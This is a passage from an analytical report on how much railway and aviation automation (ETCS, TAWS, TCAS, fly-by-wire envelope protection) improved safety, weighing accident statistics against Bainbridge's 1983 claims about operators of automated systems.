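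For these limits, the system was supposed to meet the strictest of four international reliability levels, which allows at most about one dangerous failure in 10,000 years of continuous operation. Drivers also received the limits in a weekly notice. But RAIB's final report (2019) pointed out that drivers relied heavily on the display, and that what it showed might override what they remembered from the notice. That reliance is reasonable if the display is almost never wrong, but it makes the notice a weak backup. In September 2026 RAIB began a preliminary examination of another wrong-side failure of ETCS, near Welshpool on the same route.

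### When stopping is not enough

At Fort Totten and Wenzhou, the train in front had stopped because its control system no longer had good information. Stopping is the safe response for a train on its own, but each of these trains was in the path of another, which also had to stop to avoid a collision.

A collision near Elstow, England, on 19 June 2026 began similarly. A fault in the first train's warning equipment made it stop unexpectedly, according to the Morning Star. According to White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, a second train passed a red signal at 58 mph, sped up, and braked only 10 seconds before impact. The second train's driver died, and more than 160 passengers were hurt. The drivers' union says TPWS was not fitted there and could have prevented the crash. Investigators have not yet explained why the driver passed the signal.

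Train protection also depends on the brakes and the rails. In October 2024 two trains collided head-on at Talerddig, also on the Cambrian line, and a passenger died. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) found that one train had slid past its stopping point on slippery rails. Its equipment for dropping sand on the rails to improve grip had not worked. The train also had a sander that the driver could operate by hand, but Lancefield reports in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* that it had "not occurred" to the driver to use it. ETCS was in use on the line and can command full braking, but a train still needs enough grip to stop.

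### Driverless metros

The industry distinguishes four grades of automation, and only the last two are driverless.

| Grade | Who drives between stations | Staff on the train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with train protection | Driver | Many older metros |
| 2 | Computer | Driver, who starts the train and takes over in a failure | London's Jubilee line |
| 3 | Computer | Attendant, who can drive if necessary | London's Docklands Light Railway |
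| 4 | Computer | None required | Paris Métro line 14 |

According to UITP, the international public transport association, 64 lines in 42 cities ran at grade 4 by the end of 2018, with just over 1,000 km of route. There seems to be no public accident rate for these lines to compare with one for driven lines. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety for many years. If trains ran every five minutes in each direction for 18 hours a day, 1,000 km of route would produce about 158 million train-kilometres a year. At Evans's 2019 rate for European main lines, we would expect a fatal collision or derailment only once every seven or eight years.

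A comparison would also have to account for other differences. Driverless lines are usually newer, and many have platform doors that stop people from falling onto the track. An operator could add those doors to a line with drivers and get much of the same benefit.

In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction signal to the motors had broken, so the motors ran in their previous direction. As at Wenzhou, equipment that had lost its input kept using old information. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was going backwards, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

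The worst collision on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line happened in May 2021, when an employee was manually driving an empty train after a fault. The employee drove it the wrong way and hit an automatic train head-on, injuring more than 200 people. Staff on a driverless line have to drive only when something has failed, and they get little practice.

### Where the driver's work went

On a fully automated (grade 4) train, nobody has to watch for red signals, and where there are platform doors, nobody has to watch for people on the track. Partial automation can leave the driver with a worse job. At Stratford, on the Jubilee line, a passenger fell onto the track, and a train later struck and killed them. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the case to warn of almost exactly the problem Bainbridge described in 1983: a person left with the tasks that were hard to automate and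 too little to do in between. The report also says that fitting automatic train protection throughout Britain is "a very long way off".

Other work has moved to control rooms, maintenance and engineering. Control room staff have to find out why a train has stopped, decide whether it can move and look after passengers they can't see. Technicians have to test equipment whose faults may not show up in normal running. Engineers can also introduce errors when they change the system. RAIB (2017) found that a temporary modification to the points controls caused a passenger train to hit an engineering train at London Waterloo in 2017. Both the driver and the signaller had seen indications that the points were correctly set.

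A faulty circuit or program can endanger every train that passes until someone finds it, whereas a driver who misses a signal endangers a train once. At Fort Totten, the fault went undetected for five days, until a fatal collision. But such faults are easier to find in advance than a driver's lapse of attention. The NTSB concluded that technicians would have found the faulty circuit if they had used the test Metro developed after Rosslyn.

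## How much of aviation's safety gain came from automation

Evans could estimate what train protection achieved because the records show which accidents began when a train passed a red signal. A similar estimate is harder to make for aviation because new jets, training and procedures all arrived in the same years. Airbus makes the strongest case that the aircraft themselves account for much of the safety gain.

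### The case from aircraft generations

Airbus calculates accident rates for each generation over ten-year periods. The series for the two oldest generations stop when those jets had become rare.

| Generation | Ten years to | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | About 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
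| 4 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The last two rows are the most useful because they cover the same years. A flight on a generation 3 jet was 3.5 times as likely to end in a fatal accident as one on a generation 4 jet. Excluding accidents that killed only people on the ground, the rates are 0.13 for generation 3 and 0.02 for generation 4, a more than sixfold difference.

Accident rates fell most for the types of accident that the new equipment was meant to prevent. Fatal terrain collisions were 87% less frequent in generation 3 than in generation 2, and fatal loss of control was 91% less frequent in generation 4 than in generation 3. In the last decade, generation 4 jets had no fatal accidents of either type. Generation 3 had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights. If generation 4 made half of its 293 million flights in that decade, the same rate would have produced about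 nine, so luck is very unlikely to explain why there were none.

The 87% and 91% figures are weaker evidence than the ten-year rates because they average over 1958 to 2025, and generation 2 aircraft did much of their flying when radar coverage, weather forecasts and training were worse. Including Air India 171, which Airbus leaves out, would raise generation 4's fatal accident rate from 0.04 to about 0.05.

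### Terrain warning

The ground proximity warning system of the 1970s used a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground directly below. The system sounded an alarm if the aircraft was sinking too fast for its height, closing quickly on rising ground, or flying low without its landing gear and flaps set for landing.

This system could not detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 250 knots, 2,000 feet above a valley floor, towards a slope that rises at 20 degrees. The radio altimeter shows a steady 2,000 feet until the aircraft passes over the foot of the slope, about 13 seconds before impact. The system could also fail to warn a crew descending short of the runway at a normal rate with gear and flaps down.

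Its successor, the *terrain awareness and warning system* (TAWS), arrived in the late 1990s. It stores a map of ground heights, takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation or the flight management system, and projects the flight path forwards. It typically gives a first caution about a minute before a predicted impact, which is about four nautical miles at 250 knots, and a "pull up" warning about half a minute before. It also compares the aircraft's height with its distance from the nearest runway to detect a descent that begins too early.

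In Wiener and Curry's terms, this is automated monitoring, and the pilot still has to pull up. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) wrote that no aircraft with a working TAWS had ever had a controlled-flight-into-terrain accident. But in 2010 a Polish air force Tupolev crashed near Smolensk after its crew continued an approach despite terrain warnings, and in 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet hit a mountain in Indonesia after its captain silenced the warnings. Airbus's rates exclude both crashes because neither was an airline flight.

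### Collision avoidance

The *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS) also works mainly by giving pilots instructions. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies to a query with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS queries nearby transponders about once a second and uses the reply time to calculate how far away each aircraft is. It then divides that distance by the closing speed to get the time until the two aircraft are closest.

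Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. At cruising altitude, the collision-avoidance system TCAS alerts each crew to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before the jets would meet. If they are still on course to pass too close when about 35 seconds remain, and they are nine nautical miles apart, TCAS issues instructions to avoid a collision. The two aircraft's systems coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

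This works only if both crews obey. In 2002, a controller told a Tupolev airliner over Überlingen, Germany, to descend just before its TCAS ordered a climb. The crew followed the controller, while the crew of a Boeing 757 freighter followed their TCAS and also descended. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

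Boeing counts one fatal midair collision in 2016–2025, between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS to order a climb or descent. Boeing's list for 2025 also includes two accidents in which someone was seriously injured as an airliner responded to a TCAS order.

It is hard to say how many collisions TCAS has prevented. Controllers and radar also keep aircraft apart, and collisions between airliners were already rare before TCAS, so there is no high earlier rate to compare with.

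### Envelope protection

Unlike these two warning systems, envelope protection acts on the controls. When an A320 in normal law slows and its angle of attack passes a set point, the sidestick commands the angle of attack instead of a change in flight path. Pulling it fully back then gives the largest angle the computers allow, just below the angle at which the wing stalls. In most conditions the automatic throttle also adds full power.

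Other limits stop the pilot from raising the nose beyond about 30 degrees, banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling so hard that the load could damage the structure. The limits also help pilots respond to terrain warnings. An A320 pilot who hears "pull up" can pull the stick all the way back at once, whereas the pilot of an older jet has to bring the plane close to a stall and hold it there.

The Boeing 777 and 787 use a softer form of protection, in which the controls become heavier near a limit but the pilot can push past it. Airbus puts both designs in generation 4, so its figures can't show which works better. Both designs depend on valid sensor data, which Air France 447's computers did not have.

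### Two families with almost the same record

Generation 3 includes many older designs, so comparing it with generation 4 may exaggerate the benefit of fly-by-wire. A narrower test is to compare the A320 family, which has envelope protection, with the 737 Next Generation (737NG), which doesn't. The two families do the same work, and airlines have flown them side by side for decades. Boeing publishes accident rates by aircraft type, counted from each type's entry into service.

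| Family | Generation | Hull losses (fatal) | Hull losses per million departures | Fatal hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 2 | 103 (51) | 1.76 | 0.87 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 3 | 68 (21) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 737NG | 3 | 23 (11) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A320, excluding the neo | 4 | 32 (14) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The 737NG and the A320 have practically the same rates. The comparison is slightly unfair to the A320, which entered service almost ten years earlier. At least four of its 14 fatal hull losses, including the Air Inter crash at Strasbourg, happened before airlines had any 737NGs. Without those four, its fatal rate would be roughly 0.055, about 30% below the 737NG's. But that would leave only 10 accidents for the A320 and 11 for the 737NG, so the true difference could be much larger, or it could favour the 737NG.

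The comparison therefore provides no evidence of a threefold advantage for generation 4, but it doesn't disprove one. Boeing's table also doesn't list accident types, so the A320 could have fewer losses of control and more accidents of other types.

The older 737s also weaken the generation argument. The fatal accident rate fell by 70% from the 737-300 series to the 737NG, though Airbus puts both in generation 3 and neither has envelope protection. That drop is about as large as the one between generations 3 and 4. The 737NG had better displays, and more of its flying came after TAWS was common. Older jets also tend to pass to airlines with less money for training and maintenance, which raises the older type's lifetime accident rate.

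### The same industry in different regions

Boeing's regional figures help separate the aircraft from the way airlines operate them. They assign each accident to the airline's home region.

| Airline's home region | Hull losses, 2016–2025 | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 17 | 0.19 |
| Asia and Pacific | 18 | 0.19 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 19 | 0.26 |
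| Middle East | 5 | 0.38 |
| South America | 12 | 0.83 |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 4 | 1.48 |
| Western and central Africa | 6 | 11.63 |

If only the aircraft mattered, a region that flew only generation 4 jets would have a rate of about 0.10, and one that flew only generation 3 would have a rate of about 0.44. South America's rate, 0.83, is well above that range. For aircraft alone to explain it, the region's airlines would have to make at least 14% of their flights on generation 2 jets, even if all the rest were on generation 3. Airlines in eastern and southern Africa would have to make at least 37%. Generation 2 jets now make a negligible share of flights worldwide. Western and central Africa's rate is higher than that of any generation in Airbus's table, including the first, though it is based on only about half a million departures.

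Maintenance, training, runways, air traffic control and regulation must therefore explain much of the difference between regions, and may also explain part of the difference between generations. If airlines in high-risk regions fly mostly older jets, their operating problems raise generation 3's rate. Rates by both type and region would show how large this effect is, but neither maker publishes them.

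The long-term trend doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from automation. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight has roughly halved every decade for five decades. No single generation of jets stands out in this steady decline, but airlines replace aircraft gradually, so even a large benefit from one generation would be spread over many years.

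### Engines, simulators and reporting

Engines became more reliable over the same period. Regulators expect twin-engined jets that fly up to three hours from an airport to have no more than about one engine shutdown per 50,000 engine hours. Engine failure was the main category for only two of the 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's data for 2016–2025. Better engines have surely saved lives, but they do little to explain why fewer crews flew working aircraft into hills.

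Simulators let airlines stop practising engine failures and stalls in real aircraft. Boeing counts 122 accidents since 1959 on training, test, ferry, positioning and demonstration flights, 42 of them fatal. Only one happened in 2016–2025, and nobody died. This fits the move to simulators, although the category also covers flights that have nothing to do with training. The direct effect on deaths is small, since all these accidents account for 190 of some 30,400 deaths on board. Simulators have probably done more by preparing pilots for emergencies on passenger flights, but accident counts don't measure that benefit separately.

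Incident reporting lets airlines fix a problem before it kills anyone. According to an account published by the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), voluntary reports from airline staff have contributed significantly to the country's aviation safety record. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Reports help only if someone acts on them. Airbus knew of A300 incidents before the Nagoya crash, and airlines had reported losses of airspeed readings before Air France 447.

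The effect of regulation on safety can't be separated from the effect of equipment, because regulators required much of the equipment. Air Inter's A320s had no terrain warning system when one hit a mountain in 1992, although the technology was almost 20 years old.

### Crew resource management

*Crew resource management* trains crews to communicate, cross-check and share work. It grew out of a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers traced most crashes involving human error to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United Airlines started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. In a 1978 United crash, the captain had failed to accept what his junior crew members told him, and the flight engineer had not been assertive enough.

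In 1999 Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, reviewed the evidence that it worked. They wrote that the accident rate "cannot be used" to judge the training, because accidents are too rare and the programmes differ too much. Researchers had instead measured two things:

- Attitudes. Pilots answered questions about command, communication and the effects of stress before the training, afterwards and some years later. Their attitudes generally improved, but some of the gain faded within a few years, even with refresher courses.
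- Behaviour. Observers watched crews on ordinary flights, with no consequences for the pilots. Programmes that included simulator sessions and refreshers changed what crews did in the desired direction.

A small group of pilots at every airline rejected the training, and extra courses did not help much. American courses also worked less well abroad, particularly in countries where junior staff are reluctant to question a superior.

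The part of the training that dealt with automation taught pilots to check each other's computer entries and, when busy, to fly by hand instead of reprogramming the flight management system. That advice could have helped the American Airlines crew near Cali. But Helmreich and colleagues report that a significant percentage of the pilots observed did not follow it.

This is reasonable evidence that the training changed how crews work. The training probably also reduced accidents, since crews' failure to share the work or speak up contributed to Eastern 401, Nagoya and many other crashes, but nobody has measured by how much.

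### The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which assigns the accident categories in Boeing's charts, also ran the most systematic attempt to reduce airline accidents. Government and industry formed it in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents at US airlines killed 841 people in 30 months. It aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years.

CAST's teams reviewed investigation reports, listed measures that might have prevented each accident and scored how effective each measure would have been. They proposed 106 measures against terrain collisions and 292 against loss of control, then dropped those that would do little or were impractical. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

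CAST estimated that its measures would remove 73% of the past risk, according to a 2007 article in AeroSafety World by an FAA analyst who took part in CAST. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that fatality risk actually fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, attributes the whole 83% to CAST's measures. The FAA's more cautious wording is right, because airlines were renewing their fleets at the same time.

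The work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) also relied partly on automation. Its plan against loss of control included automated envelope protection in new aircraft, along with rules on icing, standard procedures and pilot training. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks failures of systems other than engines as the largest remaining risk for US airlines, ahead of loss of control and terrain collisions.

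### Computer screens in light aircraft

Light aircraft provided something closer to an experiment. Between 2002 and 2006, American manufacturers replaced the dials in nearly all their new light aeroplanes with computer screens (a *glass cockpit*), often without changing the airframe. The NTSB's *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* (2010) tested whether the change made the aeroplanes safer.

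The study covered 8,364 single-engined aircraft built in those five years, of which 5,516 had screens and the rest had dials. Together they had 266 accidents from 2002 to 2008. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, 125 involved aircraft with screens and 141 involved aircraft with dials, so about 2% of the aircraft with screens and 5% of those with dials had an accident. But the fatal accident rate in 2006 and 2007 was higher for aircraft with screens, at 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours compared with 0.43 for those with dials.

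Part of this contrast comes from how the accidents are counted. Aircraft with dials flew more hours a year, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* notes that total accident rates per hour were about equal over the two years. The fatal accident rates are imprecise because they are based on few accidents.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) to the FAA explains that owners also used the two groups of aircraft differently. Flying schools favoured aircraft with dials, and students have many minor accidents on takeoff and landing. Owners of aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. But the pilots of aircraft with screens were more experienced, so their higher fatal rate is harder to dismiss. Screens can also fail in unfamiliar ways. In one 2007 accident, a blocked Pitot tube caused the display to lose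 airspeed, altitude and rate of climb. With conventional dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed.

A later study for AOPA, the American private pilots' association, attributed much of the difference to new, faster models that came onto the market just as screens did (Kenny, 2020, *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*). According to the study, the NTSB had not allowed for these models, which accounted for about half the flying years with screens but 43 of the 59 fatal accidents. Within each class, aircraft with screens and aircraft with dials had similar records. In established models, those with screens had fewer fatal accidents, but in every class they had more accidents on takeoff, on landing and when abandoning a landing.

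Airbus's comparison has a similar weakness. A difference in operators could make fly-by-wire look more protective in airliners than it is, just as a change in models could make screens look dangerous in light aircraft.

The evidence can be clearer for a single type of accident. AVweb's *Glass Panels Enhance Safety* reports an earlier AOPA study of light aircraft with advanced equipment, including fuel monitoring and warnings. These aircraft were 2.8% of the fleet and had no fuel-related accidents, while other light aircraft had almost three a week. At the same rate per aircraft, the advanced aircraft would have had about four a year.

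### What can be attributed, by accident type

The evidence that automation made flying safer is strongest for terrain collisions. Airbus says the share of flights with flight management systems and terrain warning rose from 68% to 99% over 20 years, so the share without them fell from 32% to 1%. If terrain collisions happened only on flights without this equipment, and at a constant rate, the overall collision rate would have fallen by 97%. It actually fell by 94%. The close match is partly luck, since the accident rates are ten-year averages and the airlines that fitted the equipment last probably had other problems. A worldwide campaign for safer approaches and landings, which the Flight Safety Foundation was running from 2001, may also have helped. But it would be hard to explain such a large fall in the accidents the equipment was designed to prevent if the equipment had played no part.

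Envelope protection probably explains much of the reduction in loss-of-control accidents between generations 3 and 4, but less than the full 91%. The two generations flew in the same decade, and the protection directly prevents the stalls and extreme banks that kill people. However, it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the airlines that fly each generation. Even if envelope protection explained the whole difference in loss of control, that would account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 fatal accidents per million flights that separate the two generations.

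Generation 4 also has 60% fewer runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway. Airbus partly credits technology that warns crews when they may not be able to stop in time. But manufacturers first fitted it in 2007, and only 18% of the fleet has it, so most of the difference must have other causes.

No one can say what percentage of the safety gain across all accidents came from automation. Better data would not entirely solve this, because the answer depends on the order in which improvements are counted. Suppose a terrain warning halves a risk and better training halves it again, so that the risk falls by 75%. The warning accounts for 50 of those 75 percentage points if it is counted first, but 25 if it is counted second. In practice the two are even harder to separate, because a warning helps only if the crew respond to it, and training affects whether they do.

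The evidence of a safety gain is weakest for autopilots and flight management systems, the automation that does most of the flying. They spread at the same time as better displays and terrain warnings, and no accident rate isolates their effect. They make navigation more precise and leave crews more time for other work, which should prevent some accidents, but crews were also relying on them in the crashes at Strasbourg and Cali.

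## Testing the 1983 prediction against the accident record

Accident reviews, experiments and the cases already described support some of Bainbridge's five claims much better than others.

| Claim | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accidents concentrate in monitoring, diagnosis and takeover | Supported | It holds in cockpits and control rooms, though less well on railways |
| 2. People who mainly monitor lose the skills they need to take over | Partly supported | Accurate flying depends on recent practice, but the link to accidents is weak |
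| 3. People do not reliably notice when dependable automation stops doing its job | Supported | Accidents, ordinary flights and experiments point the same way |
| 4. People cannot check in real time a computer that decides better than they do | Partly supported | Crews accept wrong answers and override right ones, but many of the errors were easy to see |
| 5. More reliable automation needs more training for its rare failures | Not supported | There is no direct test, and one finding counts against part of it |

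"Not supported" means that the evidence is missing, not that the claim is false.

### What the accident reviews counted

The main evidence for airliners comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). An FAA advisory committee and CAST set up the working group to update the FAA's 1996 study of crews and automation. The group read reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all more recent than the 1996 study. It also read 734 confidential reports from American pilots and controllers, used data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights, and interviewed airlines and manufacturers.

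| Factor | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Manual handling error | Over 60% |
| Poor crew coordination | Over 60% |
| Pilots out of the control loop | Over 50% |
| Reliance on automation reduced pilots' awareness | Over 50% |
| Mode selection error | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

One accident can involve several factors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The two "over 50%" rows come closest to measuring failures of monitoring. Pilots were "out of the control loop" if they had become peripheral to flying the aircraft and were not ready to take over.

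The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group chose only events that involved control of the flight path, and warned that these percentages do not apply to accidents in general. It coded what investigators had written and did not reanalyse the evidence. It was also likely to find problems it already knew about, because its categories came partly from earlier research on automation problems and its members included Sarter and Woods, who had done some of that research.

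ICAO later took up the same subject. In 2019 a working paper for ICAO's Assembly proposed that a new panel on training and licensing work out how pilots could maintain their manual skills, and that countries reduce pilots' dependence on automation. The panel's study, with analysis by the American research organisation MITRE, covered 28 accidents and 47 major incidents. The incidents help because they add evidence from crews who recovered. But accidents and incidents alone cannot show how much dependence raises the risk, because they don't show how many crews depended on automation just as heavily and landed without trouble.

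### The work left to people

The 2013 review supports the first claim. Investigators named a malfunction as a factor in only four of the 26 accidents, but named a manual handling error in at least 16.

The second number needs careful interpretation because "manual handling" also included wrong flap settings and missed taxiways. But most of the errors that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group lists from the accidents and major incidents are more serious, such as recovering wrongly from an upset or letting the speed decay. Some pilots failed to take control properly after the autopilot or automatic throttle disconnected, sometimes because they had not realised it had disconnected. Handling errors also tended to occur in the same accidents as difficult takeovers and poor understanding of the automation.

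Strauch found similar trouble outside aviation. On the cruise ship *Crown Princess*, the captain and his deputy had set the automatic navigation system for the wrong sea conditions, and the ship began to wander. When alarms warned that it had reached its turning limit, they raised the limit, which let the rudder swing further. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge.

When the turns grew, the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators are taught to do in an unfamiliar situation. His corrections made the swings larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were hurt. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of swing after an operator takes over.

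In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control room in Edmonton, Canada, but for more than 17 hours the operators thought the alarms indicated a harmless gap in the flow. They twice restarted the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. Supervisors who came to help accepted the same wrong diagnosis. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons, and the clean-up cost more than a billion dollars.

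These cases show that what Bainbridge described can happen, and not only to pilots. Strauch chose them to illustrate her argument, so they cannot show how common it is or whether it is becoming more common. He had also taken part in both investigations. Someone else could have chosen cases in which operators took over smoothly. To establish a trend, a researcher would need every accident in a given period, preferably coded by people who did not know the prediction, and a count of how often operators had to take over.

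The claim fits railways less well. At Fort Totten and Wenzhou, signalling faults put one train in the path of another, and the drivers could do little about it. HSE also traced most of the control system failures it studied to errors that designers and installers had made before the plant started running. Bainbridge had warned about designers' errors too, but that warning is separate from her claim about operators.

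### Whether monitoring erodes skill

The simulator studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and colleagues are still the best evidence for the second claim. Pilots who had recently flown more by hand, or whose routes gave them more landings, flew more accurately without the automation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites an older study by Veillette and colleagues (1995), which found that pilots of more automated aircraft used the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly when something was wrong.

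Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines do not usually collect data on it.

Crews who are not properly lined up, or not at the right speed, late in an approach should normally abandon the landing and go around. In the observers' data, they did so only 3% of the time, and in 98% of those go-arounds they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Lack of practice could be the reason, since airline pilots rarely fly go-arounds outside a simulator. But the manoeuvre is also difficult, because a lightly loaded aircraft at high power climbs fast, and the crew may have to level off almost at once while retracting the flaps and landing gear and dealing with changing autopilot modes. Without figures for earlier generations of pilots, we cannot tell from the 98% whether pilots'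 skills have declined.

Automation can also hide a weakness that was there from the start. Strauch describes the captain of a Jetstream 41 that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed two qualifying flight tests, partly because of poor instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. On his new aircraft he usually let the autopilot fly the approach but still had to control the speed himself. On the night of the accident, in cloud and snow, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. Someone who knew only that he relied on the autopilot might have blamed skill decay.

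### Noticing that something has stopped working

For the third claim, Strauch compares three accidents over nearly 30 years in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. The last two were Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214. The first was in 1984, when a DC-10's automatic throttle malfunctioned on the approach to New York's Kennedy airport. The aircraft flew about 30 knots faster than the crew had selected and ran off the runway. Investigators blamed overreliance on the automatic throttle, and airlines had 25 years to learn from the accident before the Turkish crash.

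Accident reports leave out the crews who noticed errors in time, but observers' data from ordinary flights partly make up for this. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports that crews on these flights often skipped or shortened their cross-checks, and that this rarely affected the flight path. The data they were supposed to check were nearly always right. If a computer entry is wrong once in a thousand flights, a pilot who never checks it saves time on the other 999. One airline called the resulting attitude a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots out of it.

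Experiments can compare people who monitor a system with people who control it. Wickens and Kessel found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people watching an automatic system do the same job. Strauch also cites driving-simulator studies, including one in which drivers of highly automated cars took much longer to brake when another car cut in front of them.

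Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to study the effects of automating more of a task. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*. A system at the low end might only gather or analyse information, while one at the high end chooses an action and may carry it out. A higher degree of automation improved performance when the automation worked and, less consistently, reduced workload. When it failed, however, people using more automated systems performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions.

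Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the effect carries over to real control rooms. They tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off between performance in normal operation and performance during failures. In a 2020 reply, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the experiment was not a proper test because it used unsuitable automation, did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants. They also thought the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support.

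A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, as critics of the nuclear study point out. But its participants were much closer to the people Bainbridge wrote about than most laboratory volunteers are, so the study is a good reason not to assume that the effect is as large in trained crews. The third claim stands either way, because it requires only that people sometimes miss failures of dependable automation, not that they miss more with each increase in automation.

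### Checking the computer's decisions

As the fourth claim predicts, people sometimes accept a computer that is wrong and sometimes overrule one that is right. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back emergency pumps that had started correctly, and the Tupolev crew over Überlingen descended when their collision avoidance system told them to climb.

A 2005 accident at Chicago Midway shows the other mistake. A Southwest Airlines crew used an onboard laptop to calculate whether they could stop on the runway. They were not fully aware of the assumptions behind the result, and the aircraft ran off the end.

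Flight management systems are the best evidence for the claim. The computer plans a descent using winds, speeds and altitude limits that a pilot's rule of thumb may leave out. If the two disagree, the pilot cannot easily tell which is wrong. One airline told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that one type of computer would accept a particular altitude restriction and display it plausibly, but give wrong guidance. Airlines also worried that pilots lose their sense of which numbers are reasonable when an office on the ground calculates them and sends them straight to the aircraft.

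But some crews do check successfully. On flights where observers rated the use of automation as outstanding, pilots had often worked out and discussed what a mode would do before selecting it. Calling out and confirming each mode was not enough to prevent confusion. This suggests that people can check a computer better if they form their own expectation before they see its answer.

Many of the accidents also involved only things that a person could judge. The Turkish and Asiana crews could have seen that their speed was far too low by looking at it, without having to out-calculate a computer. Their accidents support the third claim more than the fourth, and Bainbridge's phrase "an impossible task" is too strong for most of what pilots monitor.

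### Training for rare failures

There is plenty of evidence that training falls short. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites a 2011 Boeing survey of airline pilots worldwide. In their first six months on their current aircraft, 61% had repeatedly had difficulty completing tasks with the flight management system, and only 25% said their training had prepared them adequately. Although 99% thought monitoring and cross-checking were important skills, only 47% said their regular training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors.

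These are mostly problems with everyday use, though. Bainbridge claimed that the need for training grows as automation becomes more reliable. To test this, researchers would have to compare crews who use more and less reliable automation, and give some of each group extra training. No published study seems to have done this. Landman found in an experiment that varied and unpredictable training helps pilots handle surprises, which supports training as a remedy but does not show that pilots need more of it when their automation is more reliable.

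The other part of the claim is that the problem gets worse once people with manual experience retire. Ebbatson's results count against this, because pilots with more experience of older aircraft did not fly more accurately than the others. Recent practice mattered instead. This is the closest thing to a test so far, but it is one study of hand-flying at one airline, and long manual experience may still help with diagnosis.

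Strauch explains that companies may not train more, even if Bainbridge was right, because training costs money and brings in no revenue. An airline therefore has little commercial reason to go beyond what the regulator requires. Asiana, for example, told its 777 pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

### Failures that crews caught

All the accident evidence is biased against operators, because a failure that the crew handles well usually produces no accident report. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group tried to correct for this. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of 9,155 ordinary flights. The group also treats major incidents as cases where pilots successfully dealt with the danger, and malfunctions played a part in more than half of them.

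Some of those pilots had no procedure to follow. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust low on the approach to Heathrow, a situation no crew had faced before. With the stall warning active, the pilots kept the aircraft under control and its wings level until it hit the ground. The group complains that hardly any data source records what pilots do right, and fears that designers who see only the errors will remove something that safety depends on.

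This bias has little effect on the first claim, which is about where accidents happen rather than how often people fail. It matters more for the third and fourth. "Not reliably" could mean that crews miss one failure in ten or one in ten thousand, and we can't tell which from accident files. That crews catch so much fits Bainbridge's argument that advanced systems may depend more on their operators.

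### Harder takeovers and fewer deaths

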